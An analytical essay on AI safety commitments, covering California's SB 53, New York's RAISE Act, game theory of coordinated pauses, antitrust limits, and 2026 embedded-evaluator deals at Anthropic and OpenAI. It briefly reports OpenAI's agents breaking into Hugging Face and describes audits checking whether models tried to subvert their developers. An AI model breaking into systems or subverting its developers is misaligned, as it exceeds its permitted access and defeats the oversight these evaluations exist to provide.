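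The chemical studies were possible because US law has required plants to report their toxic releases every year since the late 1980s, whether or not they have signed a pledge. Researchers could therefore follow members and non-members over time. AI has no equivalent law. If governments required every developer to report, for example, what tests it ran on each model and how long the results delayed its release, researchers could repeat King and Lenox's comparison for the Seoul commitments within a few years.

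### How promises became legal duties

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The law, as METR quotes it, requires large developers of the most capable models to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for their frontier models. The companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish such documents voluntarily. Since January 2026, a company that breaks its own framework may also be breaking the law.

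According to Stelling and colleagues, a company risks a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, which is far less than a delay would cost. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $1 billion if caught would keep its promise if the chance of being caught was above 40%. Adding the fine raises the loss to $1.001 billion, so the break-even chance stays at almost exactly 40%.

SB 53 may work better by making breaches easier to discover. It requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who report dangers. If these rules raised the chance of being caught from 30% to 50%, the company would keep its promise even if the state never fined it. The law also requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and explain why it made the changes. This makes it slightly more awkward to withdraw a promise openly, and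 it addresses one of Stelling and colleagues' complaints, that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets stated criteria. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A fine of that size would lower the break-even point in the example from 40% to 25% (400 ÷ 1,600).

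Even when a law requires a company to follow its own safety framework, vague wording in the framework can make a violation hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Stelling and colleagues had warned that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

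New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. New York can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature first passed would also have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before she signed it in December 2025.

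Laws that fine companies for breaking their own frameworks give each company a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which fits this worry, but the company had supported the bill and gave competition as its reason. The Future of Life Institute also found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A researcher could test the theory by comparing all the changes companies made to their frameworks in the year before January 2026 and the year after, and checking whether they weakened firm promises in particular.

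### Whether promises hastened or delayed the law

Voluntary promises can help legislators by showing what is feasible. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the White House commitments had let policymakers see possible rules tried out in practice. For example, SB 53's requirement that companies publish and follow safety frameworks would have been harder to impose if nobody had written one. Once a dozen companies had done so, it was harder for companies to call the requirement impossible.

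But promises can also take the place of law, as John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett described in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Suppose a law would bring campaigners benefits worth 100, and they would have to spend 30 to get it passed. They will campaign for it. If companies voluntarily provide 75 of those benefits, the law would add only 25, which is less than the campaigners would spend, so they won't campaign. The companies then avoid having to provide the remaining quarter. For this to happen in AI, voluntary measures would have to provide real benefits, or people would at least have to believe that they had.

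The US record fits both accounts. President Biden obtained the first voluntary commitments in July 2023 and three months later issued a binding order that made some developers share safety test results with the government, so the promises did not delay that step for long. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that holds companies mainly to what they have chosen to write in their frameworks. The existing frameworks probably made a law easier to pass and also made it weaker.

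The promises had less influence on European rules. The EU's member states included general-purpose AI in their draft of the AI Act seven months before companies made commitments to the White House. The companies' frameworks influenced the details of the code of practice, but the EU would very likely have imposed a duty to control severe risks even without them.

Some companies have also opposed rules that resemble their promises. The Future of Life Institute told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. Such opposition is the best reason to suspect that the promises are meant to delay regulation, since a company that intended to keep a promise anyway would lose little from a law that made its rivals do the same. It is not conclusive, because a company can accept a law's aim but object to its paperwork or to the prospect of 50 different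 state laws.

Governments have also continued to collect promises, including the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for responsible development in December 2026, after King Charles had invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit and helped to host the second, but it still has no law on frontier models. Its ministers had said before the first summit that they would not rush to regulate, so the promises may have resulted from that policy rather than caused it.

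The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump rescinded Biden's later, binding executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, which outlasted the order for a time.

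## Promises that bind only if others join

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, arguing that pausing alone would help nobody. A company with that worry can instead promise to slow down if its rivals do. But if the rivals never slow down, the company can keep its promise without doing anything.

### How an assurance contract works

An assurance contract is a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed it. Many crowdfunding sites use them, charging backers only if the total reaches a stated sum. An open letter that is published only once it has 30 signatures works the same way. These contracts help because, as in the threshold model, nobody has to go first.

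Suppose four laboratories can each pay 10 for a safety study, and each study's results are worth 4 to every laboratory.

| Laboratories that pay | Net result for one that pays | Net result for one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | – |

A laboratory that pays alone loses 6. If it promises to pay only when at least three laboratories do, it cannot lose by signing. But once three have signed, the fourth gets 12 by staying out and only 6 by joining. If the promise took effect only when all four signed, the fourth would get nothing by staying out, so it would sign.

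Organisers therefore have to choose how many laboratories must sign before the contract takes effect. If all of them must sign, none can free-ride by staying out, but any one can block the contract by refusing. A lower threshold is easier to reach, but it tempts some laboratories to let the others contribute. In either case, the contract works only if the laboratories contribute once it takes effect.

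### Two games between two companies

Whether signers keep such a promise depends on what they could gain by breaking it. Suppose two AI companies each choose between slowing down and racing, and each outcome is given a number for how good it is for each company, counting both money and safety.

| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 4 | 0 |
| This company races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

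If racing alone gives 3, both companies like slowing together best. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A company that thinks the other will slow with probability p can expect 4p from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. It should slow if 4p is greater than 2 + p, that is, if p is above two-thirds. A company that is only 60% sure its rival will slow should race, even though it would much rather they both slowed. Once each company is confident that the other will slow, neither gains by cheating, so assurance can be enough without penalties.

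The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will slow down. Suppose it has four, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing, and slowing is worthwhile only if all four do the same. The chance that all four slow is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is slightly too low to justify slowing.

If racing alone gives a company 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the rival slows with probability p, racing gives an expected 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from slowing for every value of p. Even a company that is certain its rival will slow gains 1 by racing, so assurance cannot solve the problem.

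A penalty for racing after signing can make slowing the better choice. Let p be the chance, in a company's estimate, that its rival will slow, and let D be the chance of being caught racing after signing, multiplied by the penalty. Slowing is the better choice when p is above 2 − D. If D is 1.5, a company should slow when it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow. If D is above 2, it should slow whatever it expects its rival to do. If the chance of being caught is only 50%, the penalty must exceed 2 to make any difference.

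Verification can also work without a fine, if a company that discovers cheating can start racing again. If the numbers are monthly and the companies agree to slow for six months, a company that keeps the agreement gets 6 × 4 = 24. A company that cheats for three months before its rival notices and responds gets 3 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 21. If the rival takes five months, the cheating company gets 5 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 27. A company gains by cheating only if it goes undetected for more than four months.

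That calculation assumes that a head start has no lasting value, but Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) warns that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. It calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests the same. Altman told reporters that pacing AI was in everyone's interest, but this fits both games, since in each of them two companies that slow down together are better off than two that race.

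Executives may also disagree about the payoffs. An executive who believes that a company racing alone would probably lose control of its AI might value racing alone at 3 or lower, while one who expects to win the market safely might value it at 5. Neither can see what the other believes. If a company that values racing alone at 3 thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival values racing alone at 5, it can be at most 60% sure that the rival will slow, so it races. Verification therefore matters even to companies that would keep their promise to slow if their rivals did.

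### Conditional promises in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people cooperate more when they can make their promises conditional. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) had each participant offer to contribute if at least k people did so in total. Participants could protect themselves from exploitation by their choice of k, like the laboratory that pays only if three do. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos extended the idea in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, where each participant made two offers, each to give a certain amount if the group gave a certain total.

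When participants had complete information, almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning no one could have been made better off without making someone else worse off. Contributions were significantly higher than in groups that could give only unconditionally. They were still fairly high when participants had incomplete information, and did not decline over time.

These results are encouraging, but a Pareto optimal outcome can still include free-riding. If three laboratories contribute and the fourth stays out, that outcome counts as a success because every alternative would be worse for the fourth. The experiment also enforced participants' offers and let them play repeatedly, so they could revise their offers as they learned. AI companies would have to carry out their own promises and might have only one chance to get the terms right.

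Other experiments test what people should promise. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) compared three ways of negotiating contributions to a common good. Participants negotiated by computer in groups of four, with no mention of the climate. In one version, each person made an individual commitment, as countries did in the Paris climate agreement. In another, they negotiated a complex set of shared commitments, as in the earlier Kyoto Protocol. In the third, they negotiated one minimum contribution for everyone who joined.

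The uniform minimum worked best. Somewhat fewer people joined than under individual commitments, but those who joined contributed almost as much as would have been best for the group. A uniform minimum gives each member a reason to ask for more from everyone. In the example of the four laboratories, one that pays for another study alone spends 10 and gets back 4. If it persuades all four to pay for another study each, it spends 10 and gets back 16.

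The same pattern held when the contracts were not binding. This doesn't fit the simple theory of the prisoner's dilemma, in which people break any promise that nobody enforces. Some people evidently feel bound by an agreement they helped to make, or want to repay others for keeping it. It is unclear whether companies with investors and rivals would behave the same way.

In *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022) used a more realistic setting. They ran one-day conferences at six universities in Germany and Switzerland, with two committees of ten student delegates at each. Delegates drew their countries and committees at random. One committee negotiated individual commitments to cut emissions, together with a non-binding worldwide goal. The other negotiated a single carbon price that would bind every country supporting the resolution.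 A resolution needed votes from at least five countries to pass.

Both kinds of committee set about equally ambitious worldwide goals, but the individual commitments fell short of those goals, and the committees with a carbon price agreed on significantly larger cuts for 2050. More countries also joined the carbon price agreements, which surprised the experimenters. This may be partly because the delegates negotiating a carbon price knew that it came with a border tax, which makes staying out less attractive. The students were told to treat both kinds of commitment as binding under international law, so nobody could cheat.

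For AI, this suggests that companies should negotiate one rule for everyone, such as a limit on computing power for training, rather than each publish its own framework. But a common rule can still be weak. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Astrid Dannenberg and others in which everyone had to take part and the least willing member could set the minimum. About 60% of groups raised the minimum towards the best level over time, while the other 40% kept it low throughout.

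A trigger tied to danger adds another difficulty, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes groups that had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe without knowing how much was enough. It suggests that people may have to know the threshold to within 10% to 30% of its value before fear of crossing it makes them cooperate. Nobody can be that precise about the point at which AI becomes uncontrollable. A trigger based on the number of signatures avoids this problem, but it may come too early or too late.

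Promises can also increase gradually. Under a matching commitment, a country cuts its own emissions further as others cut theirs. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* shows in a theoretical model that self-interested countries could cut more and be better off this way, without extensive international monitoring. AI companies could similarly match one another's spending on safety research. That wouldn't require any company to trust a rival with a six-month lead, so we could learn little from it about a pause.

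### Five texts

Five published texts apply some version of this idea to AI. They differ in whose participation they require and in how anyone would know when to act.

| Text | Who must join or qualify | Who checks | Has the trigger been met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | A rival that is ahead, careful and has the right values | OpenAI | OpenAI has never publicly invoked it |
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | Ideally all frontier developers | Depends on the version | No, it remains a proposal |
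| March against superintelligence | 100,000 people | The organisers | No, it had 1,056 pledges by 31 May 2026 |
| Researchers' walkout (May 2026) | Enough staff at the leading companies | A website, by a method still to be found | No, it began as a request for advice |
| Anthropic's position (June 2026) | Developers at or near the frontier in several countries | The developers, with systems that do not yet exist | No |

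In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years, and OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case.

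This promise applies only if OpenAI decides that a competitor is both ahead and trustworthy, and nobody else has a say in that decision. The rival does not have to give up anything. Five years later, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

Altman (2026) left the clause out of *Our principles*. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026) reported this as the end of the promise to step aside, in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. But OpenAI still had the 2018 charter on its website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company has formally withdrawn the promise.

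*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together when a model fails. The failed model's developer would pause work on it and on similar models, and the other developers, once notified, would pause work on similar models too. They would investigate, add safeguards and resume only after passing a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

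Besides pausing training, developers would stop releasing similar models, restrict access to those already in use and withhold related research. This promise is much broader than the if-then commitments of single companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, OpenAI's framework applied only to OpenAI. A shared scheme could have required OpenAI's rivals to stop work on similar models too.

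Alaga and Schuett left the most difficult terms open, including what counts as failing and which models are similar. They also saw that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back competitors, and that a lagging developer might do the same to catch up. They preferred a version in which all developers hire the same auditor, who runs the tests and decides when work can resume.

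The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, invites people to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty banning superintelligence. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people sign, because small marches can send the wrong message, according to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the site of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The organisers would then set a date, normally with at least a month's notice.

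The page's designer wrote in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March* that such conditional pledges were easy to offer. At the time, 711 people had signed, and he hoped to pass 1,000 so that newcomers would think the march might happen. The count had passed 1,000 by the end of May, which was about 1% of the target. MIRI was still asking for pledges in August.

Readers disagreed about the threshold. One wanted to start with 10,000 marchers, arguing that a first success would attract more people to the next march. Another would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000. The designer thought the two sizes of march would take similar amounts of work, and that organisers would need favours from famous people that they could not easily request twice. Nobody can check whether those who pledged would come. One reader expected to be free on fewer than half of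 possible dates, so even 100,000 pledges might produce a much smaller crowd.

Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers would make the pledge instead of companies. They would first answer a survey about the terms they could accept, then pledge to stop working on AI capabilities for some number of months if enough colleagues at the leading companies did the same. They could take leave, walk out or work only on safety. A website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the companies. The proposed list of companies included Alibaba, DeepSeek and five American developers.

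Keeping names secret until enough people have signed protects the signers, but it makes the count harder to trust. The website would have to confirm that signers worked at these companies, and the proposal offered no risk-free way to check a work email address. Once the walkout began, managers and colleagues could see who had kept the pledge, and many signers would still have a lot to lose. For instance, a foreign researcher on an American work visa may have only 60 days to find a new employer after losing a job.

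In its June essay, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It wrote that if developers had systems to check one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". Because Anthropic wrote only that it "expects" to do this, the statement is closer to a forecast than a promise.

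Anthropic set demanding conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to confirm that the others had stopped. The essay also says a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges disputes, but it proposes none. Anthropic's delay of a training run in November 2026 does not meet these conditions, because they concern what other developers do.

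### A promise that may never take effect

Critics object that a pledge doesn't constrain a company if its condition can't be met. Fortune (2026) called a pause agreement among the leading companies unlikely while three of them were preparing to sell shares to the public. It added that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its own share sale the week before. Within the previous month, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, called the essay more strategic marketing than a real attempt to restrain developers.

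A simple calculation supports the critics. If a pause would cost a company $10 billion and has a 1% chance of being triggered, the expected cost of promising to join is $100 million. A company that would gain goodwill worth more than that should make the promise even if it has no interest in a pause. The clearest case is OpenAI, which cited the conditional promise in its charter as evidence of good incentives and never had to act on it.

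Companies can raise or lower the chance that the conditions for a pause will be met. A company that wants the pause would pay for research on verification, let inspectors in before its rivals did, and name the developers whose participation it required. A company that wanted only the credit could keep its promise from taking effect by refusing inspection. Anthropic said that its institute would do research and help build the systems that a credible pause needs. Its spending on that work and the access it gives outsiders would be better evidence of its intentions than the June essay.

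Campaigners have tried to make companies state their conditions. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, announced a protest in March. About 140 people planned to ask the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI whether they would stop developing new frontier models if every other major laboratory credibly did the same. Anthropic came close to answering in a June statement, which does not mention the protest. For another protest in July, Trazzi expected about 200 people and asked the companies for a commitment instead of a statement.

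Two companies may each sincerely promise to slow down if the other does, yet both can keep racing without breaking their word, because neither condition has been met. They need a rule that starts both obligations at once, such as a date on which everyone stops if all have signed by then. The march has such a rule, since everyone's pledge takes effect at the same number, but Anthropic's statement has none.

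### When Chinese developers stay out

A pause by American companies might let Chinese ones overtake them. Alaga and Schuett considered this fear overblown in 2023. They argued that a pause was unlikely to last long enough for that, that American export controls limited China's access to advanced chips, and that Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier models because they feared trouble with the Communist Party. The last reason has held up poorly, as Axios was reporting by July 2026 that Chinese models were closing the gap and that American companies and policymakers feared losing the lead.

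In the two-company game, suppose that slowing together is still worth 4 to each American company if no outsider overtakes them, but 0 if one does. Both companies prefer slowing together to racing together as long as the chance of being overtaken is below 50%. But if racing alone is worth 3, either company would be tempted to leave the agreement once that chance rose above 25%. Between 25% and 50%, the agreement could therefore collapse even though both companies would rather slow together than race together.

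Alaga and Schuett's reply about the length of a pause still holds for a short one. If American developers are six months ahead, they would lose at most half their lead in a three-month pause, provided their rivals carry on at the same speed. A year-long pause would need China to join. Some campaigners accept this distinction between short and long pauses, and others do not. MIRI claims on its march page that a ban in a single country would not be useful, while one reader replied that a well-timed American slowdown of a few months to a year could greatly reduce the danger.

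For a longer pause, the solution is to make Chinese participation a condition. Anthropic asks that laboratories in several countries take part, and Trazzi's request in July added China by name. This protects the signers but makes the condition harder to meet. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that rival companies and several governments would have to accept the same limits at once, and that no treaty obliges them to.

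A Chinese signature would not be enough without some way to verify compliance. Z.ai, for example, signed the call for red lines but had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Enderle thinks tracking scattered computing power and research is far harder than monitoring nuclear facilities. Anthropic similarly contrasts AI with missile silos, which are easier to monitor. But it also cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles, as proof that rivals can build a verification system, though it adds that such systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls the idea an extremely complex process of arms control.

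### Whether competition law forbids it

Competition law may prevent even willing companies from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they condemn some types of agreement, such as those to limit output, without considering any justification. A joint pause would take the form of an agreement between competitors not to develop or release products.

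A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it agreed to weigh the benefits. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that this would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead concedes that judges might treat AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by state governments, which don't have to follow federal policy.

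The legal risk depends on which of Alaga and Schuett's four versions the companies choose.

| Version | Who checks | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Each company pauses voluntarily under public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract to pause | The other companies | High, because it may count as a ban on output |
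| Each company signs separately with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a contract, but still present |
| A law requires the pause | A regulator | Largely disappears |

Commitments, notification, verification and penalties would make a pause work in a prisoner's dilemma, but they also create the legal problem because they help to prove that the companies had an agreement. Alaga and Schuett suggest that companies could avoid this by each promising to pause without discussing it with the others. But such promises would lack the common starting rule that conditional commitments need. Sharing one auditor is a better compromise, although one company's failed test would still restrict what another could sell.

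Felstead reports that the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and that several submissions ask for protection for joint safety work. The agencies could remove much of the legal uncertainty by explaining when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Felstead does not want a general exemption, because a few powerful companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

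Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. He also considers it the least likely solution in the near term. An American statute would not by itself settle the legal question in Europe, where Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty separately prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

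## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress for a law that would slow every American frontier developer at once. Felstead considered a similar statute the cleanest solution and the least likely. In the four months before Amodei's request, AI company staff, two chief executives and the White House had all made public statements about slowing frontier AI or opening it to inspection. The companies acted on some of these statements within weeks, so what they said can already be compared with what they did.

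| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman matches its pledge on evaluators |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
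| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six METR staff have access to its systems |
| Late October | Anthropic's share prospectus mentions a delayed training run |
| 5 November | METR reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes a second essay, and OpenAI publishes one on limits to superintelligence |

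### A pledge and its match

The employees' letter appeared about two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan reported that more than 1,200 AI workers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta were behind it. The title of Amodei's September essay nearly repeats a phrase from the letter, a small sign that he had it in mind.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restates the three steps of Amodei's earlier plan. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would work together to govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In September, Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the first step and made no firm promise about the pace of its development.

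The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. The break-in and the criticism that followed can explain why OpenAI wanted to reassure people. But the company had faced both for two months, so they cannot easily explain why Altman made this particular promise on the same day as Amodei. Unless the two men had arranged it beforehand, Amodei's essay very probably caused Altman's pledge.

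The essay may have changed the timing and wording of OpenAI's promise more than the company's general view. Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution". *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reported that he favoured coordinated slowdowns where necessary and expected companies' voluntary frameworks to become mandatory standards, perhaps with outside auditors.

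Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false impression of what recruits care about. Altman's quick reply is a good example of the race in stated positions, but it takes longer to see whether conduct follows.

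The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, came 17 days after the two pledges. OpenAI says that under the accord it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, which is less than giving assessors the kind of access an employee has.

### What each company delivered

To turn the pledges into contracts, the companies and outside reviewers had to agree on who controlled the results. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* carries a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, and a person familiar with the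 talks said the company had recently become more open.

| | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six from Apollo Research for four months, plus METR, Goodfire and Transluce |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever each evaluation needs, such as unreleased models, source code and training data |
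| Conversations with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks | Apollo can talk to researchers, but can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Right to publish | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions that METR may question in public | Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

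The detail about conversations at Anthropic comes from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. Apollo's terms appear in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI can also restrict Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect its intellectual property.

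By default, METR's team at Anthropic can look at most of what the company's risk staff see and decide what seems worrying, while OpenAI's assessors start with an agreed question and get what they need to answer it. Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, including that training did not reward them for subverting their developers and that they have not tried to do so inside the company. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI's approach could still uncover serious problems, but an assessor with a narrow question is less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

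The rule on conversations could matter just as much. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model. Apollo can publish that fact if it finds the warning in OpenAI's records, but if nobody wrote the warning down, it needs OpenAI to confirm that it happened. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer said.

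Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but concluded that the arrangement does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

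OpenAI had partly answered this when it announced the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company called them a first phase, with more embedded work to follow, and said they gave assessors "deep access" and the context to find failures OpenAI had not anticipated. Since Altman set no deadline, this is a fair reason not to call his pledge broken, but it does not show that OpenAI has kept it. OpenAI can satisfy the Accord without yet having done what Altman promised.

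Anthropic has delivered more, but only to METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's account of biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so it has less freedom to publish than Apollo has at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own reviewers.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks, which Anthropic had used as a comparison, get whole teams of resident examiners. Employee-level access also gives the six people a great many documents to read. Krell still considered the agreement a real step and wanted the number of evaluators to grow as the models became more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the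 best news he had seen all week.

Some outside scrutiny would have happened without the pledge. In May 2026, METR had already published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, using non-public material from the company, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR had also investigated the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. Anthropic's pledge therefore adds a permanent presence for evaluators, wider access and narrower grounds for redaction.

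### What METR has published

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November, but they probably did not result from the pledge. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the work "began well before and is separate from" the embedded evaluators, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR started the work on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

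METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of it. On that estimate, if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

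The other report compared a risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Findings like this justify having evaluators, because nobody could have made them from public documents.

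Much of the evidence for METR's conclusions is still secret. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR wrote about 100 pages, drawing on internal data and around 15 interviews. Anthropic had the right to redact anything and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. McCandlish replied that revealing what drove the speedup would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He may well be right, but readers cannot check, and a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason.

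The embedded team has better terms. According to UA.News, the grounds for redaction are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The causes of faster research do not obviously fall under any of these. If the team reports on the same subject, readers can see how much difference the new terms make.

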